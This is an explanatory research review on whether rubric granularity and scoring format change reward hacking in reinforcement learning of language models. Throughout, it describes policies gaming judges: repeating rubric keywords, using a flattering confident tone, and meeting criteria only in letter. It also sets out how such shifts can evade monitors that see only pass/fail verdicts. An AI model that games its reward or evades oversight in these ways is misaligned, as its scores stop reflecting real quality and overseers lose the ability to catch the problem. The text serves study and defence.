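# Does rubric granularity change how exploitable an evaluation is under optimization?

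## Evaluation formats and how an optimizer exploits them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score an answer by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the code against tests. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the quality of an answer to an open-ended medical question depends on correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning.

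The score comes from a judge, usually a second language model. Whoever sets up the training chooses the form of the judge's verdict, which can be a list of yes/no checks, a rating from 1 to 10, a single grade given with a list of criteria in view, or a choice between two answers. Training rewards the model (the *policy*) for scoring well, which is only roughly the same as answering well, so the score can rise while the quality of the work stagnates or falls. This is usually called reward hacking. A finer or coarser verdict might make reward hacking easier or harder, or might only change the form it takes.

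### One answer in four formats

A real rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted) makes the formats easier to compare. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published training data with a separate rubric for each question. One question describes a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting with only about 150 mEq.

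The rubric has seven criteria. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq earn 5 points each. Explaining why the first dose is only partial earns 4. Showing the arithmetic earns 3, as does using the patient's weight and blood values, and reading the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis earns 2. The seventh criterion is a pitfall, weighted −1, for failing to mention the risks of correcting too fast.

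Here is an invented reply: "Full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours."

With a *binary checklist* the judge rules on each criterion separately, met or not met. This reply gets credit for the formula, the dose and the arithmetic, and for nothing else. The standard way to turn such verdicts into a reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

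Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. For negative criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues award the points for avoiding the fault, and they divide the total by the sum of the absolute weights. Under that rule the reply earns 13 of a possible 23 points, a score of 0.57. The choice of weights is a matter of judgement. Gunjal and colleagues trained with one fixed weight per category (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, 0.9 for pitfalls). Those weights give the same seven verdicts a score of 0.51.

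A *Likert score* is a rating on an ordered scale. In the simplest version that Gunjal and colleagues tried, the judge sees the question and the reply and rates overall quality from 1 to 10. It might return 8 because the dose is right and nothing looks wrong. A *holistic score with the rubric in view* is also one number from 1 to 10, but the judge reads the seven criteria first and decides how much each one counts. It might return 6 after finding that the reply misses four of them. These two scores are made up, but the checklist arithmetic follows from the rubric.

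A *pairwise preference* requires a second answer. Suppose another reply adds that the doctor should give only part of the full amount at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. This reply would score 18 out of 23, or 0.78, on the checklist. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks it over the short reply and records only that choice.

| Format | Verdict on the short reply | What it keeps | What it discards |
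|---|---|---|---|
| Binary checklist | 0.57 | Which requirements the reply met | How well it met each one, and anything the list omits |
| Likert score | 8 out of 10 | An overall impression, including things nobody listed | The reasons behind the number |
| Holistic score, rubric in view | 6 out of 10 | An overall impression steered by the list | Which criteria counted, and for how much |
| Pairwise preference | Loses to the longer reply | The order of the two answers | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is any good |

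A preference still has to become a number before a model can train on it. One way is the win rate: Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, have the judge compare every pair in a batch of answers and reward each answer with the share of the others that it beats. The older way is to train a separate reward model on many comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write as

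$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)/\beta}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the underlying qualities of the two answers and $\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. With $\beta=1$, people choose an answer that is one point better 73 percent of the time, and one that is three points better 95 percent of the time. The reward model works backwards from such frequencies to a continuous score. So a format that collects the coarsest possible verdicts can end up training the policy on very fine ones.

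### Three meanings of granularity

People use "granularity" to mean at least three things. *Scale resolution* is the number of distinct values a score can take, from pass/fail up to a continuous number. The *scoring unit* is the piece that gets its own verdict, which can be one criterion, a group of criteria, or the whole answer. *Rubric size* is the number of criteria.

The size of the scoring unit and the coarseness of the scale often change together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics into holistic ones, which give a single overall judgement, analytic ones, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic ones, which mark each criterion as met or not met instead of scoring it by degree. Moving from analytic to atomic rubrics both shrinks the scoring unit and coarsens the scale, so if training then goes better or worse,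 either change could be the reason. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also distinguishes scoring a shorter stretch of text, such as a sentence or a reasoning step, from splitting one overall aim into several checklist items that all apply to the full answer.

Each verdict in the bicarbonate rubric has only two values, but the total can be any whole number of points from 0 to 23. That makes 24 possible scores, more than twice as many as a 1-to-10 rating offers. Rubric totals also distinguish most answers in real training data. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), with eight answers per question, only 5.8 percent of answer pairs tied on rubric points in medicine, and 20.6 percent in science. The individual verdicts in a binary checklist are therefore coarse, but the reward computed from them mostly is not.

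Using more criteria can reduce the effect of random judge mistakes. If the noise in each criterion's score is independent and equally large, the noise variance of the weighted average falls by a factor of $(\sum w_j)^2/\sum w_j^2$, which *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) calls the effective number of criteria. For the seven criteria above, it is 529/89, or about 5.9, slightly below seven because the weights are uneven. Independence is a strong assumption, though. A judge that overrates confident phrasing will err in the same direction on all seven criteria, and adding an eighth won't correct that bias.

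The judge can see one answer or two, and this choice is separate from all three. A judge that sees two can compare them as a whole or criterion by criterion, with or without a rubric, and can report either just the winner or a margin.

### How a score becomes a training signal

How much any of this matters depends on what the training algorithm does with the scores. Gunjal and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues and many others use *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. It works like this:

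1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original work, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*).
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

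In symbols, for an answer $i$ with score $r_i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Only score differences within the group affect training. If all sixteen answers score 0.57, or all score 0.95, the policy learns nothing from that question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proves that the total weight in the shared denominator of the weighted sum also cancels, so scoring an answer as 13 points or as 13/23 trains the model identically.

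The division in step 3 can give small score differences the same weight as large ones. Four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers that score 0.797, 0.799, 0.801 and 0.803 get the same advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. The first group might range from poor to good, while the second might be four equally good answers scored by a judge with a slight bias toward one phrasing, yet the policy moves just as far. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which answer scored higher, not on the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues, who work on image generators, call the effect an "illusory advantage". They derive that, other things equal, the size of the update is inversely proportional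 to the standard deviation, so near-ties are amplified most.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can inflate small score differences, but pass/fail rewards mostly avoid this problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why for models that recommend films and books. If eight answers get scores of 0 or 1 and the scores are not all equal, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by at most a factor of 1.51 between questions. (It still gives slightly more weight to questions that nearly every answer gets right or nearly every answer gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions.) Fractional rewards have no such minimum standard deviation. When the reward was the share of 40 people who had suggested a title, a title named by one person could earn the same advantage as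 a title named by all 40. Li and colleagues describe this as a worst case. One run with the fractional reward did diverge, but with controls on answer length, that reward trained about as well as their pass/fail one.

A checklist total is also a fraction, so scoring each criterion yes/no does not give the protection of a yes/no reward. If eight replies to the bicarbonate question are identical except that one adds a remark about overcorrection, that reply gains 1 point out of 23. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it were the only one of the eight to pass a pass/fail test.

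*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues against collapsing everything into pass/fail, because GRPO needs score differences within a group and partial credit supplies them. Whether those differences help presumably depends on where they come from. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) splits each observed score into true quality plus the judge's error, so the score differences GRPO acts on combine differences in quality with differences in error. When the answers are close in quality, the differences in error can easily be larger.

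### When the score and the quality part ways

Researchers need two scores to detect reward hacking. The *proxy score* is the one that training raises. The *reference score* estimates real quality, and comes from a stronger or independent judge or from criteria that training never used. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used one model as the judge during training and three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to grade the same answers against the same rubrics for evaluation only. They treat this panel as a better judge but don't claim that its grades are the truth. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agreed with each other in other studies.

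The classic picture of the two scores parting is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they declared a reward model with 6 billion parameters to be the "gold" standard of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and on those labels they trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ selection, which means drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, flattened and fell. For best-of-$n$ it followed

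$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from where it started. The $\alpha$ term is the early gain and the $\beta$ term the damage (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the Bradley–Terry formula). Gold quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance all of the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues guessed the formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, where it still held.

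Those were GPT-3-era models, and the paper is now more history than a description of current practice. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues revisited the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how high the peak can get. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons raises it, but very slowly. Both papers optimized one continuous score for the whole answer, learned from pairwise preferences, and neither varied the evaluation format. They show how optimization affects an imperfect score, but not whether using a checklist would change that effect.

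### Three things to exploit

A proxy can be imperfect in different ways, and the evaluation format probably affects them differently.

The first is noise, meaning score differences between equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a model can correctly say Novak Djokovic (men's singles) or Robert Farah (men's doubles). Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scores Djokovic at −1.3 and Farah at −19.3. It scores Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, at −18.8, so a correct answer ranks below a wrong one.

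The effect of such gaps depends heavily on whether they are random or stable. Gao and colleagues analyze the random case, where the proxy is true quality plus independent noise that is normally distributed or tightly bounded. Part of any gain in the proxy then comes from selecting lucky scores, in proportion to the noise's share of the variance. If quality and noise have equal variances, only half of the gain is real. True quality still rises, so this kind of noise exaggerates progress but cannot cause the fall in true quality, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers drifting outside the range where the proxy had learned to judge. Viswanathan and colleagues are concerned with the stable case. If the judge reliably prefers singles champions, or a certain tone, the policy can learn that preference, perhaps more easily than it can learn to answer well.

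Judge error means giving credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet. For example, the patient-data criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both the man's weight and his blood values, but the short reply uses only his weight. If a lenient judge marks the criterion as met anyway, the reply gains 3 points and its score rises from 0.57 to 0.70.

A rubric gap is a quality that matters but that no criterion checks. None of the seven criteria checks whether the rest of the answer is true or whether its length is sensible. A reply could meet all of them, add a false claim about another drug, run to three pages and still score 23 out of 23 from a flawless judge. Better judging remedies judge error but not rubric gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing the training judge with stronger judges on the same rubric, and then comparing strong judges with and without the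 rubric. They found both problems in trained models.

Letter-only satisfaction, which is closely related to the rubric gap, means meeting a criterion as worded without serving its purpose. For example, a reply may tack on a remark about overcorrection that is accurate, so the judge is right to credit it, but that may not help a doctor decide anything. Shan and Shao describe cruder versions, such as a policy that repeats the rubric's keywords or announces that it has ensured safety.

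This leaves two competing predictions about coarse criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that if a score doesn't distinguish between two equally good answers, the policy can't learn a spurious preference between them. If that is right, coarser scores should leave a smaller gap between proxy and reference when the judge and criteria stay the same. The other prediction is that a yes/no criterion mainly teaches the policy which words get a yes. The policy would then keep gaming the evaluation by satisfying only the letter of the criteria. Its answers would keep scoring well under the rubric, even with a strong judge, while judges grading without the rubric would find them getting worse.

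Both claims could be true, since the first is about scale resolution and the second is more about scoring units and what the rubric lists. Separating these effects requires experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed. Gunjal and colleagues compare a weighted checklist with a holistic grade, which changes the scale, the scoring unit and who does the weighing at once.

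## What theory predicts for coarse and fine scores

No scoring format can rule out reward hacking in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. It proves that if any policy is allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that don't rank them at all. If the set of policies is finite, some proxies can score policies with different true rewards as ties and still be unhackable. People who use a coarse score accept ties like these in the hope that the distinctions it still makes are correct.

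More recent arguments concern when that bet succeeds. On scale resolution, one argument favours a coarse score and another a finer one, but the two are compatible. On the scoring unit, the argument is about how much reward a policy gets for meeting a criterion when it is scored alone or as part of a group.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the answers to a question fall into a finite number of quality classes, and that all answers in a class are equally good. For the Wimbledon question there are two classes, right and wrong. They then measure two properties of a score. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score, and *oversensitivity* is one minus specificity. Two continuous scores almost never match exactly,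 so a gap no larger than some tolerance $\epsilon$ counts as a tie:

$$D(\epsilon)=\Pr(r_a>r_b+\epsilon \mid u_a>u_b),\qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon)=\Pr(|r_a-r_b|\le\epsilon \mid u_a=u_b)$$

Here $u_a$ is the quality class of answer $a$ and $r_a$ is its score. In the Wimbledon example, with a tolerance of 3 points, the reward model Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83 percent and a specificity of 25 percent. Reward model benchmarks mostly compare a good answer with a bad one, so they measure discriminative ability but not oversensitivity.

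A reward model can rank answers of different quality perfectly and still be highly oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. Suppose each step up in quality raises the score by 1, and each score contains a uniformly distributed error between −1/2 and 1/2. The lowest-scoring answer at one quality level still outscores the highest-scoring answer at the level below. But an answer's error is the same each time it is scored, so a policy can learn to exploit it.

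We can get the two probabilities from a unit square with the error of answer $a$ on one axis and the error of answer $b$ on the other. Every point in the square is equally likely.

- If $a$ is one class better than $b$, the gap between the scores is $1+e_a-e_b$. The gap is $\epsilon$ or less only in a corner triangle whose two short sides have length $\epsilon$. That triangle has area $\epsilon^2/2$, so $D(\epsilon)=1-\epsilon^2/2$.
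- If the two answers are equally good, the gap is $e_a-e_b$. It exceeds $\epsilon$ in one direction or the other in two corner triangles whose short sides have length $1-\epsilon$. Together they have area $(1-\epsilon)^2$, so $\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon)=1-(1-\epsilon)^2=\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$.

With a tolerance of a tenth of a quality step, discriminative ability is 0.995 but specificity is only 0.19. This excellent reward model therefore scores about four out of five pairs of equally good answers more than a tenth of a step apart. A larger tolerance raises specificity but treats more real differences as ties. The average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, with a tolerance of two thirds of a step. GRPO applies no tolerance, so it responds to every gap in scores, however small.

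Now replace the score with pass/fail, and let $d$ be the distance between the cutoff and the centre of a quality class, in quality steps. A share $1/2-d$ of the class passes and a share $1/2+d$ fails. Two equally good answers then get different verdicts with probability

$$2\left(\tfrac12-d\right)\left(\tfrac12+d\right)=\tfrac12-2d^2$$

The probability is 1/2 at the centre of the class, 0.375 a quarter of a step away, and zero at the edge, where $d=1/2$. If there are only two classes, every good answer passes and every bad one fails.

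A cutoff through the centre of the lower class also lets half of the worse answers pass, so half of the comparisons between better and worse answers end in a tie. The false differences that remain become as large as real ones. Under the raw score, two equally good answers differ by a third of a quality step on average. With a cutoff through the centre of their class, half of such pairs differ by a full pass/fail step, so the average false gap rises to half a step. Under these assumptions, a cutoff reduces the average false gap only if it lies more than about 0.29 of a step from the centre. The theorem therefore supports a well-placed cutoff, but not the much stronger claim that coarser scores are safer.

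Finding the right place is easy in the model because the errors are bounded and the classes never overlap. Viswanathan and colleagues also treat normally distributed errors, where the classes do overlap and no cutoff is perfect. Their formulas give these values for two quality classes, a tolerance of 0.1 and a cutoff halfway between the classes:

| Standard deviation of the error | Measure | Raw score | Pass/fail |
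|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a quality step | Discriminative ability | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| A quarter of a quality step | Specificity | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Half a quality step | Discriminative ability | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Half a quality step | Specificity | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The cutoff barely reduces discriminative ability when the reward model is accurate, but reduces it by a fifth when the model is noisy. Most of that loss comes from ties. The noisy model's raw score ranks the worse answer higher 7.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the pass/fail verdict. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the cutoff improves the average of discriminative ability and specificity at every noise level and every tolerance below one step. That average weights the two equally, but someone whose policy rarely produces a good answer might care much more about recognizing one.

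When Viswanathan and colleagues split the scores of four reward models at the median for each question, discriminative ability fell from between 93 and 99 percent to about two thirds. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies cutoffs to individual criteria. The judge's raw score for a criterion is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". With an older 7-billion-parameter judge, averaging these scores ranked 93.5 percent of answer pairs correctly, while averaging yes/no verdicts ranked 74.1 percent correctly and left many answers tied. With a stronger 27-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 96.9 and 91.0 percent. But Fan and colleagues only test pairs in which one answer meets more criteria than the other, so their comparison leaves out what coarse verdicts gain on equal answers.

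Ties also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model's scores barely vary across the answers the policy currently gives, however accurate the model is. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on training time is ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

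The variance of a pass/fail score can be high or low, depending on the share $p$ of answers that pass. It equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half pass and about 0.01 when one in a hundred passes. If one answer in ten passes and GRPO samples eight answers per question, all eight get the same score 43 percent of the time, which leaves no training signal for that question. Viswanathan and colleagues reply to Razin and colleagues that the source of the variance matters, because score differences help when the answers differ in quality and do harm when they don't. That seems right, but low variance can still be a problem, because the cutoff that separates good answers from bad ones most cleanly may be one that the policy hardly ever clears at the start of training.

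These results concern one score with one cutoff. In a binary checklist, each criterion has its own cutoff, and the total adds up their mistakes. Suppose seven criteria each have an independent one in ten chance of giving two equally good answers different verdicts. The two answers then get the same verdict on all seven only 48 percent of the time. A checklist of quite specific criteria can still have an oversensitive total, and more criteria make this more likely.

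The predictions also depend heavily on the assumption that answers fall into quality classes. If quality varies continuously, two answers are almost never exactly equally good, so specificity has nothing to measure and every cutoff discards real information. Answers to a trivia question clearly fall into classes, but explanations of a treatment decision might not. Viswanathan and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that people can only perceive differences above some size. Their proofs also require errors of the same size in every class, and their main results on cutoffs assume only two classes. Nobody knows in advance where the class boundaries lie, so their practical method estimates groups of equivalent answers from the reward model's uncertainty. Training runs are needed to test whether that reduces reward hacking.

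### What pass/fail verdicts leave out of sight

Anyone monitoring training for reward hacking also depends on the judge's verdicts. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) concludes that pass/fail verdicts are too coarse for an overseer who sees every verdict on every criterion but has no other evidence.

In Cole's model, the judge reaches a verdict by comparing an unreported score with a cutoff. If the pass mark is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, four answers that score 40, 55, 65 and 80 get fail, fail, pass and pass. Moving every score halfway toward 60 gives 50, 57.5, 62.5 and 70, which turns the comfortable pass into a fairly marginal one but changes no verdicts. Stretching the scores away from 60 wouldn't change them either. Because every answer gets the same verdict as before, collecting more verdicts can't reveal that the scores have changed.

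Suppose the judge also reports "partially met" for scores between 45 and 60. The answer whose score rose from 40 to 50 now changes grade, and the overseer can notice the change.

Cole's theorem makes this exact for normally distributed scores. A pass rate determines only how many standard deviations the average score lies above the cutoff. With a cutoff at 0, scores with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 give a pass rate of 69 percent, and so do scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. With a second cutoff at −1, the middle grade contains 24 percent of answers in the first distribution and 15 percent in the second. Because the distance between the cutoffs is known, the share of answers in each grade determines both the standard deviation and the mean.

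With many criteria, the overseer can also look at how often any combination of verdicts occurs together. Even so, two sets of normally distributed scores produce the same joint pattern of pass/fail verdicts whenever they differ only by a stretch factor for each criterion, centred on that criterion's cutoff. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances before the change, $\tau$ the cutoffs, and $D$ a diagonal matrix of positive stretch factors, the hidden changes are exactly

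$$\mu'-\tau=D(\mu-\tau),\qquad \Sigma'=D\,\Sigma\,D$$

In this model, the stretch factor must equal 1 for every criterion with at least three grades, so a fourth or fifth grade removes no further ambiguity. Lengthening the rubric with yes/no criteria is not a substitute for a finer scale, because each new criterion adds its own unknown stretch factor along with its information.

The result is weaker if we don't assume normality. A third grade still fixes one more point on the scale, but changes within a grade go undetected. For example, every "partially met" answer could fall from 58 to 47 and keep the same grade.

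Some changes can't be detected on any scale, however fine. Cole models ordinary improvement as a rise in one shared factor, roughly the overall competence that the judge perceives. Each criterion responds to this factor with its own strength, or *loading*. If three criteria have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the shared factor rises by 0.5, their average scores rise by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the policy instead learns a flattering, confident tone that raises the judge's scores by the same amounts, the two score distributions are identical before any rounding into grades, so reporting continuous scores wouldn't help. An overseer could in principle detect a tone that raised all three scores by 0.3, because those increases aren't proportional to the loadings.

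Cole proves that when scores are normal and their covariances stay the same, a shift in the averages passes for improvement only if it is proportional to the loadings. A separate proof shows that a perfect imitation of improvement exists for any number of grades, even if the scores are not normal. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate flags such an imitation at most 5 percent of the time, regardless of the number of answers. The overseer therefore needs outside evidence, such as known correct answers, an independent judge or a careful reading of the responses.

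Cole tested the theory on a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on two problem sets, MATH and SciBench, which covers college-level science. A 27-billion-parameter judge graded seven criteria as not met, partially met or met. Cole fitted the statistical model to 8,192 early answers per dataset, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5 around the pass mark. The pass/fail distributions were identical in all 14 cases, as the theorem guarantees. With three grades, 1,024 answers were enough to detect each stretch at least 96.5 percent of the time at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. These detection rates are an upper limit, because the test used the exact distributions, both of which a real monitor would have to estimate. The theorem also assumes that the cutoffs stay fixed during training, but on both datasets they drifted by much more than sampling noise.

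The model of ordinary improvement was only approximately right. On MATH and SciBench it predicted later verdicts much better than an assumption of no change, with errors in the grade shares of 0.119 against 0.322 and 0.076 against 0.314. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it did worse than assuming no change, with an error of 0.142 against 0.106. Cole suggests that criteria may change separately on varied clinical tasks instead of through one shared factor. This is a serious limit in practice because developers use rubrics for tasks like open-ended medical advice, while mathematics usually has an answer to check.

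Cole constructed the perfect imitation on paper. The shared factor rises in one policy, while in the other it falls and a matching shift makes up the difference. The fitted model predicts true accuracies more than 18 percentage points apart, yet each of the 2,187 combinations of grades is as frequent under one policy as under the other. Cole found no such change in ordinary training. In ten runs, Cole deliberately rewarded presentation and penalized soundness, and all ten left visible traces in the verdicts. Four searches through pools of sampled answers found no exact case either. They did find one reweighting of the answers that raised the reward by 3.1 points and lowered true accuracy by 4.4, but it missed the thresholds Cole had set. Exact imitation seems hard to produce by accident, which is reassuring, but an inexact imitation could still escape a monitor that has limited data and an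 approximate model.

### Learning from a score and monitoring it

Viswanathan and colleagues want to remove some score differences that Cole wants to keep. Both start from the fact that when a score difference doesn't change the verdict, a policy trained on verdicts can't learn from it, and an overseer who sees only verdicts can't take it as a warning.

This also makes the hidden stretch less alarming. If no verdict changes, a pass/fail reward doesn't change either, so it doesn't push training toward the stretch. The stretch could still arise as a side effect of something else, such as a length penalty, which might reduce comfortable passes to marginal ones. The pass/fail reward wouldn't counteract that.

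A shift that imitates improvement is more dangerous, because it moves answers over the pass mark and so earns reward on any scale, coarse or fine. Viswanathan and colleagues' bounded model excludes large shifts by assuming that errors never exceed half a quality step. If a confident tone raises the judge's score by more than that, a bad answer can pass even when the cutoff is perfectly placed.

The two papers do conflict on what to reward. Cole recommends a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a criterion that the answer misses, partly meets or fully meets. In the model of Viswanathan and colleagues, the extra cutoff is harmless only if it falls on a real boundary in quality. If answers either meet a criterion or miss it, a "partially met" grade can separate answers that are equally good, and the policy will learn from that separation. One compromise is to have the judge record three grades, train the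 policy on pass/fail, and keep the middle grade for monitoring. Neither result rules this out. However, a judge that chooses among three grades may set a different threshold for a pass than one that answers yes or no, so the two kinds of pass might not be interchangeable.

### What each criterion pays

Neither argument explains why a policy would favor one criterion and neglect another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers an explanation based on the scoring unit. In a weighted sum, each criterion adds a fixed number of points regardless of its difficulty. With equal weights, a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care adds as much to the score as a reminder to drink water, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't reliably do and the reminder is easy to include. Prioritizing the decision therefore doesn't increase the policy's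 expected reward, and a few more reminders can make up for a wrong decision.

The alternative is *conjunctive aggregation*, which credits a group of criteria only when all of them hold. To compare the incentives, let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, and ask how much the expected reward rises per unit increase in $p_i$. With positive weights, the weighted sum gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

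Under conjunctive aggregation, a group $G$ carries the combined weight of its members. If the criteria hold independently of each other, the expected reward from the group is that weight times the product of the probabilities, so

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}w_j}{\sum_j w_j}\;\prod_{j\in G,\,j\ne i}p_j$$

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and five of them form a group. The policy meets four of the five with probability 0.9 and the hard one with probability 0.2. Under the weighted sum, the marginal reward of every criterion is 0.1. Under conjunctive aggregation, the hard criterion's marginal reward is $0.5\times0.9^4$, or about 0.33, and an easy one's is $0.5\times0.9^3\times0.2$, or about 0.07. Improving the hard criterion by ten percentage points therefore adds 0.033 to the expected reward, instead of 0.01. A policy that gives up on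 the hard criterion loses all of the group's reward, whereas under the weighted sum it loses only 0.02 of the 0.38 that these five criteria contribute.

Within a group, the criterion that the policy meets least often always has the highest marginal reward. But grouping raises that reward above its value under a weighted sum only if the policy meets the other criteria often enough. In this example, it must meet each of the other four more than about 67 percent of the time. If it meets them only 30 percent of the time, the marginal reward of the hard criterion drops to 0.004, a twenty-fifth of its value under the weighted sum, so a policy that is weak on every criterion gets almost no guidance.

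Ties add to this problem. The group of five earns a reward only 13 percent of the time, so if it were the whole reward, all eight answers would tie at zero in about a third of GRPO groups of that size. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical checklist into a single all-or-nothing unit, all the answers received the same reward in between 63 and 66 percent of GRPO groups.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses the same trade-off between criteria with a gate. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two, and otherwise earns the weighted sum. If one answer in five passes the gate, independently of the other criteria, meeting an optional criterion worth 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.02. The gate removes most of the incentive to meet optional criteria first, but it also leaves the policy with little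 credit for partial progress while it still fails the essential ones.

The assumption of independence is doubtful for most rubrics. In the bicarbonate example, an answer can hardly explain why the first dose is partial without recommending a partial dose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that a flat sum ignores such links, and it adjusts each criterion's score using a graph of the dependencies for that question. Links between criteria also change the marginal rewards in a group, because the product in the formula is replaced by the probability that an answer meets the other criteria given that it meets the hard one. If the policy makes the right decision only in answers that also meet the four easy criteria, the marginal reward of the hard one is 0.5 instead of 0.33. If explaining the decision leaves less space for the easy items, the marginal reward falls below 0.33.

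Even under a weighted sum, a judge's mistakes can change how much each criterion counts. Fan and colleagues show that a criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. A perfect yes/no judge has a gap of 1 on every criterion. For their 7-billion-parameter judge, the average gap was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria. If the judge separates good from bad triage with a gap of only 0.4 but detects a reminder about fluids with a gap of 0.9, then at equal weights the reminder raises the average score more than twice as much as good triage does. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gap can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly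 because rescaling magnifies noise on the criteria the judge handles worst.

Part of the price argument can be tested without training anything. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them, and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 100 points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
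| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

The weighted sum gives a lot of credit for naming an item and deducts almost nothing for dropping the most important advice. The formula predicts that grouping will remove the credit for naming and make the key recommendation more valuable, but only the first happened. The second probably didn't happen because the untrained model rarely completes a group, and deleting another piece from an incomplete group doesn't lower the score. The needless test is a rubric gap, since no criterion forbids it. It clearly lowered the score, by 5.8 points, only with rewritten groups, each of which includes a written condition that voids the group.

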